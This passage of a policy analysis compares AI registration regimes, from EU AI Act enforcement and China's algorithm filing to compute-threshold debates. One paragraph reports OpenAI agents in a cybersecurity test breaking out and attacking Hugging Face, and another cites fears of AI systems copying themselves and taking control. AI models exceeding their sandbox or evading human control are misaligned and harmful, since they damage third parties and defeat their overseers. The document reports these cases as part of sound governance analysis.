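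The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review". The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that summer's amendments to the Act, still sets it at 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have published a replacement figure by December 2026.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The notification duty carried no fines in its first year, but the Commission still expected companies that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model for the EU market on 2 August 2025 to notify it within two weeks. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined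 up to €600 million, compared with $1,000 a day for failing to register in New York.

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, describes two sets. One asked developers, including some of the most advanced, how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor use after release. The other asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. As Euractiv describes them, neither set was mainly meant to find training runs that companies had failed to notify.

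Accounts differ on the date of the requests. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, dates them to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August.

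It is also uncertain how binding the requests were. Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but says that under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company need not answer a "simple" request. According to Euractiv, companies must provide the information, but the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first. The requests were formal, but a company that missed the first deadline probably did not yet risk a fine.

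By October the Commission was reviewing the replies. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission has not named any of them. The article also reports that the 30 or so companies were asked about safety, whereas Euractiv and Mondaq report that they were asked about copyright. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has been found to have broken the law.

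Not every provider received the safety questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had been in close contact with some providers for months. The guidelines encourage such informal cooperation during training, so officials may know more about some models than the short notices contain. They may also learn more from companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which independent experts, including Bengio, drafted to help providers comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories and reports that Meta has not signed. According to the guidelines, companies that have not signed may receive more requests for information.

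None of this shows how many models providers have reported to the Commission. The Commission's page on general-purpose obligations gives an email address for notifications, but no count of notices or list of models. The Commission may have published these elsewhere. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether a company reported its model on time or estimated its compute accurately. An employee who knew of an undeclared run could report it through the Commission's whistleblower tool.

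## What does China's algorithm filing system record?

China's filing system records services that reach the public and the algorithms behind them. A provider has to file if its service could influence what people think or lead them to act together, regardless of how much compute was used to train its model. The country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, built the system through three sets of rules between March 2022 and August 2023. All three were in force before the scientists met at Ditchley Park.

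### Three sets of rules

The regulator began with the programs that choose what people see online. Together with three other agencies, it issued rules for news feeds, search results, shopping recommendations and similar services, in force since 1 March 2022. The translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gives the trigger as a service "with public opinion properties or having social mobilization capabilities". Within 10 working days of starting such a service, the provider must submit through an online system:

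- its name, the form of the service and the field it operates in;
- the type of algorithm;
- its own assessment of the algorithm;
- the information it intends to make public.

Officials then have 30 working days to decide. If the papers are complete, they must accept the filing, issue a number and publish the entry. Otherwise they refuse and explain why. On this timetable, a service could run for eight weeks before the regulator decided. The provider must also report changes within 10 working days and cancel the filing within 20 working days of closing the service.

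The rules do not define the trigger. A news feed with millions of readers clearly meets it and a program that schedules machines in one factory does not, but many services fall in between. The rules cover "generative or synthetic" algorithms, among other types, so they applied to some generative AI before chatbots became popular.

The filing website opened on the day the rules took effect. China Justice Observer's *China Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) reports that companies use the site to submit and track their filings, and that the public can look up the results. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, the regulator published its first list on 12 August 2022, with 30 algorithms from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Shavit mentioned this registry in his paper on checking training runs.

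In January 2023, new rules extended the system to "deep synthesis", which covers technology that generates text, speech, music, images or virtual people, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026). The condition for filing is almost the same as before. Providers must file if they offer a service "with the attributes of public opinion or the capacity for social mobilization", in the translation held by CYRILLA, a database of digital law. They follow the 2022 filing procedure, so the deadline and contents are the same.

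The new element was a duty to file for "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. A company that built a voice generator for a video app might have to file even if it had no users of its own. In June 2023, Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that the regulator had asked providers and technical supporters that had not yet filed to do so as soon as possible.

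The rules for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Article 17, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), again applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms under the 2022 rules. Article 17 sets no deadline of its own, so providers formally still have 10 working days after the service starts to file.

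These Interim Measures also treat a company as a provider if it offers its model through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. A developer therefore cannot avoid the duty by leaving the public-facing app to its customers.

### One chatbot, step by step

Suppose a company in Beijing has trained its own model and wants to offer a chatbot to the public.

1. The company assesses its own service against a technical standard, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. The standard covers the training data, the model and the safety measures around it. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which compares a draft of the standard with the Interim Measures, shows how the checks on training data follow from the law. Some concern the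 source of the data, which must be lawful. Others look for prohibited content, or check the work of the people who label the data.
2. The company tests what the chatbot produces. The Interim Measures prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. They also require steps to prevent discrimination. The company prepares a set of test questions and a list of keywords for the service to block.
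3. It submits its materials to the local office of the regulator. ITBear's *大模型规模化落地加速，2026年企业算法与大模型备案全流程指南* (2026), a guide on a technology news site, lists what officials look at, including the model's architecture, the sources and quality of its training data, the risks in its output, the user agreement, the test questions and the blocked keywords.
4. The national regulator completes the filing and adds the chatbot to a public list.
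5. The company displays the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on its product page.

Beijing officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months, partly by guiding companies individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by then, more than anywhere else in China. GMT8 Press is a minor outlet, but two months is plausible for a review that covers training data and the model's answers as well as paperwork.

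A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model can use a lighter procedure called *dengji*, usually translated as registration. Its local office handles the case without a national filing, presumably because the regulator has already examined the model. The rules leave officials with three kinds of record:

| | Algorithm filing | Generative-service filing | Local registration |
|---|---|---|---|
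| Object | An algorithm in a public service | A generative AI service | An app or function that directly calls a filed model |
| Authority | National and provincial regulators | National regulator, through the local office | Local office |
| Main subject | How the service uses the algorithm | Training data, model, output and safety measures | Use of the filed model |
| What users see | A filing number and a link to the entry | The model's name and filing number | The model's name and a filing or "online" number |

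Article 17 of the Interim Measures mentions only the security assessment and the algorithm filing, but the regulator also runs a separate filing procedure for generative services under the Measures. A chatbot provider may therefore need to complete both filings and may appear on two official lists.

### The latest counts

Providers had completed 1,245 generative-service filings and 955 local registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives the totals for two months earlier. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the number added that year. Subtracting the additions from those totals gives the figures for the end of 2024.

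| Date | Generative services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Providers completed 497 filings in the first ten months of 2026, compared with 446 in all of 2025. Local registrations grew even faster, which suggests that many new products use existing models.

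These figures count services. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en el país* (2026) warns against reading them as the number of models or companies. One company can file several services, and many services can use the same model. The November notice gives no total for algorithm filings, which belong to the older system.

The Chinese list is much larger in scale than the American proposal for quarterly notices, which officials expected to cover at most 15 companies. It would be a poor way to find the few most powerful models, because an entry for a frontier model looks much like one for a small customer-service chatbot.

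### Filing as approval

Filing is not formally a licence. Under the 2022 rules, officials can refuse a filing only if the materials are incomplete, and the Interim Measures deal separately with activities that need a permit under other laws. Providers can also launch a service before filing. On this reading, the system resembles the register McKernon and colleagues proposed.

In practice, generative-service filing works much more like approval. The security assessment gives officials a reason to question the product itself, and they can order a provider to correct problems. An app that completes local registration receives a *shangxian* ("going online") number, a name that suggests companies normally deal with the regulator before they launch.

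Enforcement also makes it difficult to operate without filing. In April 2026 the regulator began a campaign against abuses in AI products, with failure to file or register among its main targets. By July, officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品* (2026). The campaign also targeted weak content filters, missing labels and the deliberate contamination of training data, so that total may include products that had been filed.

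According to the same report, Huawei added a check to its app store for filing and for labels on AI-generated content. Hadfield and colleagues had wanted business customers to enforce their register by asking developers for proof of registration. A large app store can enforce filing more effectively because it can keep an unfiled product off millions of phones without waiting for each customer to ask.

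A similar campaign in 2025 began by targeting unfiled models. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that officials in Shanghai directed 15 large platforms to remove unfiled AI products, along with advertisements and tutorials for them. It also reports that local authorities imposed penalties that year mainly for content safety violations and failure to file or register.

A provider that ignores an order to correct a missing algorithm filing faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or roughly $1,400 to $14,000. Officials can also suspend updates to the service, and under the Interim Measures they can suspend a generative service entirely. A month-long suspension of service would cost a large company far more than the fine. If a provider used false materials to obtain its algorithm filing, officials must cancel the filing.

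The regulator's notices list only successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies it turned away or how many changed their models to get through. The evidence that filing amounts to approval is therefore the length of the process and what happens to unfiled products. This evidence is fairly strong for chatbots and similar services but weaker for ordinary recommendation algorithms, where filing may still be close to simple record-keeping.

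The rules apply to foreign companies that serve Chinese users from abroad. If an overseas service breaks the rules, the regulator can have other agencies use "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking access.

### Compute, internal models and open weights

Neither the 2022 list of filing contents nor the Interim Measures require providers to report training compute, and ITBear's list of what officials examine doesn't include it. A provider can describe its training data in detail without stating how many operations it used to train the model.

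Officials could probably work out a model's training compute through an inspection. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms when inspected. AGORA's translation lists the "models" of the training data among the things they must explain, but the Chinese word, *guimo*, means "scale", so an inspector could ask how many tokens a company used. If the architecture documents also gave the number of active parameters, the inspector could estimate the compute with the usual formula. But an official has to request these figures, and nothing in the rules suggests that anyone collects them routinely or compares the result with a threshold.

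The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could train a very large model and use it for years to write its own software without filing it. The exemption depends on who uses the service, so it would apply no matter how capable the model was. A company still training its first public model also has nothing to file yet.

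Open-weight models are harder to classify because the Interim Measures do not mention them. A company that offers a chatbot has to file it, whether or not it also publishes the model's parameters. If it only publishes the parameters, it is not clearly providing a service that generates content. The regulator could argue that the company is a technical supporter under the deep-synthesis rules, at least once someone builds a public service on the model. Anyone who downloads the model and offers a chatbot in China would also be a provider.

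Running a model on a user's own device does not by itself exempt it from filing. In July 2026, 网信北京's *关于发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026) announced seven filed services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence. In those cases a company supplies a finished product to the public, which is different from publishing only a model's parameters. Officials have shown some interest in open-source material, however, and during the 2026 campaign they removed nine open-source datasets that broke the rules.

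Officials may learn more once a service is running. Under rules from September 2025, most network operators must report larger security incidents to the provincial regulator within four hours, according to Mondaq. A guide for generative AI services issued the same month calls for immediate reports of serious incidents, such as a large data leak. The four-hour deadline is much shorter than New York's 72 hours, but officials would not learn of a training run without incidents under either rule.

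In August 2025, the industry ministry and other agencies published draft rules for ethics reviews of AI research, which would apply earlier in development than the filing system does. Mondaq reports that projects on a list would need a second review by outside experts, and that the list included highly autonomous decision-making systems, systems that combine humans and machines, and systems that can guide public opinion. Officials could learn about a project through such a review before there was a product. But the need for a second review would depend on the purpose of the research, so an ordinary language model might not be on the list even if its training run was enormous.

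### Proposals for a threshold

Some Chinese proposals come closer to what the scientists requested. Legal scholars have drafted AI laws that would single out "critical" or foundation models, in some cases by compute or size. These drafts have no official status, but they offer lawmakers a trigger for regulation that does not depend on a service's ability to influence public opinion.

*AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, published in September 2024 by TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, contains the clearest proposal from an official body. It recommends registering AI systems "whose computing and reasoning capacities have reached a certain threshold" and systems used in particular industries. Developers would have to be able to keep these systems safe throughout their life cycle, from design and research to maintenance.

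Like the Beijing statement, this combines compute with capability and leaves out the numbers. But the committee wanted to register systems and did not mention training runs. "Computing capacity" could mean the compute used for training or the computing power a system uses in operation. The English text joins computing and reasoning with "and", so a system might have to pass both tests. The life-cycle duty includes research and development, but the framework does not specify whether developers would register that early.

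The framework's list of dangers goes well beyond prohibited speech, the main concern of the filing rules. It includes automated cyberattacks, help for non-experts with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI systems will copy themselves, acquire resources and try to take control from humans. A threshold based on computing and reasoning makes more sense for these dangers than one based on public opinion, because a model could help someone make a weapon without having a large audience.

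The framework is guidance, so companies can legally ignore this recommendation. It also does not specify who would keep the register or what an entry would contain. TC260 issued a second version in 2025, but as a standards committee it cannot require registration on its own authority. The cyberspace regulator or the legislature would have to do that.

### "Tiered and category-based management"

China's government has used a more general phrase from these documents in its diplomacy. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, released in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, calls on countries to "explore tiered and categorized management" (translation by Geopolitechs, 2025) and to set up systems for testing AI risks. It also recommends sharing information about threats and making AI services traceable. It does not propose a register or a threshold, although the IDAIS scientists, in the same city, had just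 asked developers to tell governments about dangers in models with critical capabilities.

Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), issued a year later in Shanghai, again proposes to "explore tiered and category-based management". In a separate point, it describes frontier models as a potential threat to finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport, and asks leading companies to be prudent in their research and to deploy such models safely. It does not connect this point to the tiers or ask companies to report anything to a government.

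Tiered regulation in Chinese law is older and broader than the EU's approach of setting stricter rules for models with more compute. The 2022 rules already required officials to grade recommendation services by their influence on public opinion, their content, their number of users, the importance of their data and how much they interfere with users' behavior. Under the Interim Measures, regulators were also to set rules for generative AI by type and grade. Neither document mentions compute. Of the official texts described here, only the 2024 framework links a tier to computing capacity.

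President Xi Jinping spoke at the 2026 conference about keeping AI under human control. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of Chinese statements, quotes him calling for technological monitoring and early warning systems. A register of training runs could be part of an early warning system, but so could incident reports or tests of finished models. MIRI is an American group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. None of the statements it collected mentions registration, although it has an interest in finding signs of Chinese support for international limits on AI.

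### Binding changes in 2026

The main new binding rules on AI services in 2026 cover services that imitate human personality or behaviour, such as companion chatbots. They took effect in July, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). The regulator's figures for September and October include one filed service of this type. Like the earlier rules, the new ones depend on how the public uses a service, not on how a company trained the model.

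The revised Cybersecurity Law, adopted in October 2025, also includes an article on AI for the first time. According to Mondaq, the article supports AI development while stressing ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks. It is general and might provide a legal basis for more detailed rules later, but it does not create a register of models.

A comprehensive AI law could go further, and official plans for one became firmer during 2026. etnet reported that the legislature promised in March only to strengthen its research on AI legislation, and that the State Council, China's cabinet, then included comprehensive AI legislation in its work plan for the year. On 31 July, the state planning agency said it would speed up work on the law (IT Home, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026), and it repeated the promise on 3 November.

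The next day, China still had no national law devoted to AI, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). The planning agency's promises concern the pace of legislation, so it is unclear whether the law will set a compute or capability threshold or simply give the existing filing system a firmer legal basis.

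## Which training runs do these rules catch, and which do they miss?

DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 4 differ in training compute by a factor of about 150, so they are a good test of what each set of rules covers. The table below applies the revoked US order, California's SB 53, the EU AI Act and Chinese filing to all three models, regardless of start dates and jurisdiction. For China, it assumes that the company offers the model to the public as a chatbot that could influence public opinion.

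| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | US order (revoked) | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | Chinese filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No report | Not covered | No notification, unless the Commission designates the model | Provider files the chatbot |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | No report | Not covered | Provider notifies the Commission | Provider files the chatbot |
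| Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 (estimate) | Company reports | Covered, with heavier duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Provider notifies the Commission | Provider files the chatbot |

None of these models is close to a threshold. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed three times as much compute to reach the EU threshold. Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times the EU threshold, but would have needed 2.6 times as much compute to reach the American one. The American rules would apply to Grok 4 unless the estimate of its compute were five times too high.

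Other models are much closer to the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that spans almost exactly the gap between the two thresholds. Its range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, includes the American threshold, and Epoch calls its central estimate "speculative". Anthropic presumably knows the true numbers, but an outsider cannot tell whether Opus 4 would have fallen under the US order.

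The US and EU rules select models by compute, whereas Chinese filing rules select services by public use. All three models appear in the Chinese column only because each is assumed to be a public chatbot. If xAI had kept Grok 4 for its own engineers, the US order would still have covered it, but the Chinese filing rules would not. The provider of a small chatbot trained with 10^22 FLOP might have to file it in China but would have no obligations under the other three rules.

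A compute threshold can also catch a weaker model and miss a stronger one. The EU threshold catches Llama 3.1 405B but misses DeepSeek's V3, which is the stronger model if DeepSeek's own tests were fair. The Commission could still designate V3, but it would first have to notice and assess it.

### When a government would find out

Suppose a company decides on 5 January to start a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP on 1 March. Training ends in June, the company releases a chatbot on 1 September, and a serious accident follows on 1 November. Officials would hear about the run at very different times under different rules.

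| Scheme | First news of the model | News of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| US quarterly notices (proposed, never final) | 15 January | No specific duty |
| EU notification | By 19 January | Provider must report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | 1 September, or earlier through a summary of risks from internal use | By 16 November, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger |
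| Chinese filing | Before launch in practice, mid-September at the latest on paper | Within four hours for larger incidents, under separate rules |

The Commission would hear about the model more than seven months before California's public report. Belfield suggests that police and cybersecurity agencies could spend that time preparing for criminals using the model, and that schools and job centres could prepare for its effects on their work. He also wants companies to name their outside testers before training and say how many weeks the testers will have, so officials could check after release whether the companies had kept to their plans. The EU's notice would give officials the early warning but would not name the testers.

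Some companies have promised more than the law requires. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Belfield, they agreed to assess risks before and during training and to share with their home governments details they could not publish. They agreed to share these details only "as appropriate", so each company can decide what to share and when.

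Harm can also come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported the same month that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Developers can run tests like this on unreleased models, so a rule that begins at release would give officials no warning.

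Of the duties in force that July, the EU's notification duty was the most likely to have given a government advance notice of such a model. It would have applied if training had used more than 10^25 FLOP and OpenAI planned to offer the model in the EU, although the Commission could not yet impose fines. California might have received a summary of risks from internal use, but only if OpenAI had already identified the danger. President Trump's early-access scheme was voluntary, and China's filing rules exempt models that the public cannot use. The revoked US order would have given officials the most information, because it covered security and red-team results as well as training plans. None of these rules would have required OpenAI to announce the particular test in advance. Officials could have used a register to find out whom to call, but registration would not have kept the agents inside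 their test environment.

### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler concede that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean greater risk, but each of these links is imperfect.

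Supporters of using compute as the measure argue that better measures are harder to use and come too late to give notice of training. Compute is also hard to manipulate. A developer could lower a model's score on a particular test to avoid regulation without making the model much weaker, but cutting training compute while keeping the same methods produces a worse model. Cloud companies can also check how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the design of its model.

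Heim and Koessler also argue that compute tracks a developer's ability to pay for compliance. They estimate that renting enough chips for 10^25 operations would cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. At the same rate, a run the size of Grok 4's would cost $350 million. Epoch AI estimates $490 million, which is reasonably close given that Heim and Koessler call their rental price optimistic. Few universities or new companies can spend that much on one model. But the number of operations that a dollar buys has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold covers developers with less money over time.

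They conclude from this that a crude measure should trigger only cheap duties that officials can easily reverse, and that expensive or final decisions should depend on better evidence. Crossing a compute threshold should therefore lead to notification and tests, and the test results should determine which safety measures the developer must take. EU law already treats large websites similarly. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses, although a large audience does not prove that it is dangerous.

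*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. On this view, compute can be used to decide which training runs must be registered, but not which ones get a licence.

### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She points out that neither the US nor the EU had explained why it chose its number. To choose one scientifically, a government would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which amount of compute, and researchers have a poor record of predicting this.

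Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, easily outperformed the older BLOOM 176B with only 4.5 percent as many parameters. She also tracked a public leaderboard of open models for two years, during which the best daily scores among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.6 percent to 77.2 percent. Better data and training methods explain much of this improvement. The comparison counts parameters, not compute, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. But it shows that size is an unreliable guide to performance, especially between models of different ages.

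Hooker also describes how a developer could avoid the US order's lower limit for biological models by keeping the biological share of the training data below half, so that only the general limit applied. By 2024, one biological model had already exceeded the lower limit sixfold without clearly being more dangerous than its predecessors. The limit could therefore miss a more worrying model while covering a fairly harmless one.

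Hooker was right that the rules of the time left much unclear about how to count training operations, but the Commission's 2025 guidelines have since settled a good deal of this for the EU. She also asked how to count a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3. Counting every operation during training resolves this, because the total includes the operations of all the experts. Her question about systems built from several models is harder, because each model could be below the threshold even though the combination is more capable than any of them.

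Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds, and they are largely right about thresholds that trigger a duty to register or notify. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a government makes some companies register unnecessarily, the extra paperwork is negligible beside the possible harms from AI. This argument deals well with models registered by mistake, but it doesn't address dangerous models that a register leaves out, and Hooker's evidence about small models is mostly about those.

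*Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in the commentary newsletter Hyperdimensional, adds that thresholds give companies another reason to use less compute. It notes that US export controls already push Chinese developers to do so by limiting their access to chips. The extra incentive from a simple register is probably weak, because the American proposal would have taken each company about 330 hours of work a year, while cutting the cost of a $70 million run by 90% would already save $63 million. The incentive would be stronger if crossing the threshold brought expensive tests or long delays.

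### What newer models have shown

Hooker wrote in July 2024 that no model in use had reached 10^26 operations. Grok 3 was the first in Epoch AI's data to do so. xAI released it in February 2025, a month after Trump revoked the order. The order also covered planned training, so xAI would probably have had to report the run during training.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is a harder case for defenders of compute thresholds. It probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on many useful tasks, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The reason is how OpenAI divided the work between pre-training and post-training, the later stage in which a developer improves a model that can already predict text.

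Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for teaching models to reason then made post-training far more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that, with these methods, a developer could reach the same performance using a tenth of the pre-training compute and the same amount of post-training compute. If the same saving applied to a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the new total would be about 2 × 10^25, below the American threshold but above the European one.

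Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5, so it is unclear which thresholds it crossed. Epoch does report that in the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of these models must have used less than about 6 × 10^25. The American threshold of 10^26 would have missed them, while the EU's lower threshold would have caught those that used at least half as much compute as GPT-4. This is strong evidence against the American threshold, but weaker evidence against using compute at all.

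Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary and OpenAI's next main model to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing the forecast would require a reliable figure for that model's training compute.

The shift to post-training also weakens the case for one of Heim and Koessler's recommendations. They wanted regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much, and at most about 14 percent in the large models that they knew of. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for the new methods tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would grow from 1 percent of pre-training compute to an equal amount in eight months, though Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year. The EU's method of counting compute from all stages works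 better if post-training has become a large part of the total.

Counting every stage of training still leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers a question. A model can become much more capable without further training by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, or by producing a hundred answers and picking the best. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current thresholds do not capture this.

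The official training compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the compute used to answer users. Producing a token takes about two operations for each of the model's 37 billion active parameters, or 7.4 × 10^10 operations, ignoring attention. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 7.4 × 10^14 operations. DeepSeek could produce roughly 4.5 billion such answers with the compute it used for training. The official figure would be the same whether users asked for quick replies or for the best of a hundred long ones.

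Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that improvements made after pre-training can raise performance by as much as using up to 5 to 20 times the training compute would. A model that started at DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and gained that much would perform like one trained with 1.7 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, but its official compute count would stay below it. Heim and Koessler would account for these gains when testing the finished model and when choosing the threshold.

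Distillation could also let developers avoid notification. Suppose a developer trains a parent model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, keeps it in-house and uses it to teach a smaller model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU doesn't count the parent's training compute toward the smaller model's total, so the smaller model could stay below the threshold. The developer might not have to notify the Commission about the parent either, unless the Commission treated it as essential to a public product.

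Registering training runs would handle distillation better than registering released models, because someone has to train the large parent model first. Under the US order, a company would have reported that run whether or not it planned to sell the result. The Beijing statement's clause on training runs would have had the same advantage. Registering runs would not help if the parent belonged to another company and the smaller model learned from the parent's public answers.

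### How many models will qualify?

As the largest runs keep growing, a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how quickly that number will rise. They projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and assumed that developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent after that. They then divided this training compute between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when runs within a factor of ten of the year's largest typically took about 90 percent.

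| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The first figure in each cell is the median, and the range in brackets covers 90 percent of the simulated results. Epoch AI separately projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, which is close to the median of 24. But both forecasts use Epoch AI's data, so any errors in it would affect both.

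Kumar and Manning checked their model against the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within the predicted range. They had built the model with data from those same years, which makes the result weaker evidence that its forecasts are accurate. Their data also end before the new reasoning methods. If more companies follow OpenAI in doing extra post-training on smaller models, there may be fewer very large runs than the model predicts. But Epoch AI's database contains only well-known models, which makes an undercount more likely.

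The totals also do not equal the number of notices the Commission will receive, because they include models that companies offer only in China and older models with extra time to comply. They also leave out versions that other companies have modified.

Kumar and Manning worry that so many models could strain regulators. A plain register should cause only modest strain. China's regulator recorded 497 generative-service filings in the first ten months of 2026, three times the median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Testing 165 models for dangerous abilities would take much more work than listing them. A government could keep a low threshold for the list and use a higher one, or a capability test, to decide which models to examine.

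### Lower, relative and capability thresholds

Regulators could catch efficient models by lowering the threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals for treaties that would apply from 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Any of the first three would cover DeepSeek-V3. But the burden would grow quickly as the threshold fell. In the 2023 data that Kumar and Manning used, 4 models exceeded 10^25 FLOP, 19 exceeded 10^24 and 54 exceeded 10^23. The true numbers were probably higher, especially for the smaller models.

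Several of these treaty proposals would do far more than register models. One would allow only a joint international laboratory to train above 10^23 FLOP, and would ban any run above 2.5 × 10^25. That plan would have banned Llama 3.1 405B based on a measure that even its defenders call crude. A register could use the same low threshold and do much less harm if the threshold turned out to be wrong.

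Another reply is to let the threshold move with the largest model. Hooker proposes setting it at a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Kumar and Manning consider a simpler version: a regulator would cover any model within a factor of ten of the largest so far and could update the figure every three months. They forecast that this would catch 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with 90 percent ranges from about 6 to 35.

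The largest model before 2024 in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A relative threshold set at a tenth of that, 5 × 10^24, would have caught Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and narrowly missed DeepSeek-V3. A wider version, covering models within a factor of about 32 of the largest, would have started at 1.6 × 10^24 and caught both. Kumar and Manning forecast that this version would cover 20 to 24 new models a year, which still seems manageable.

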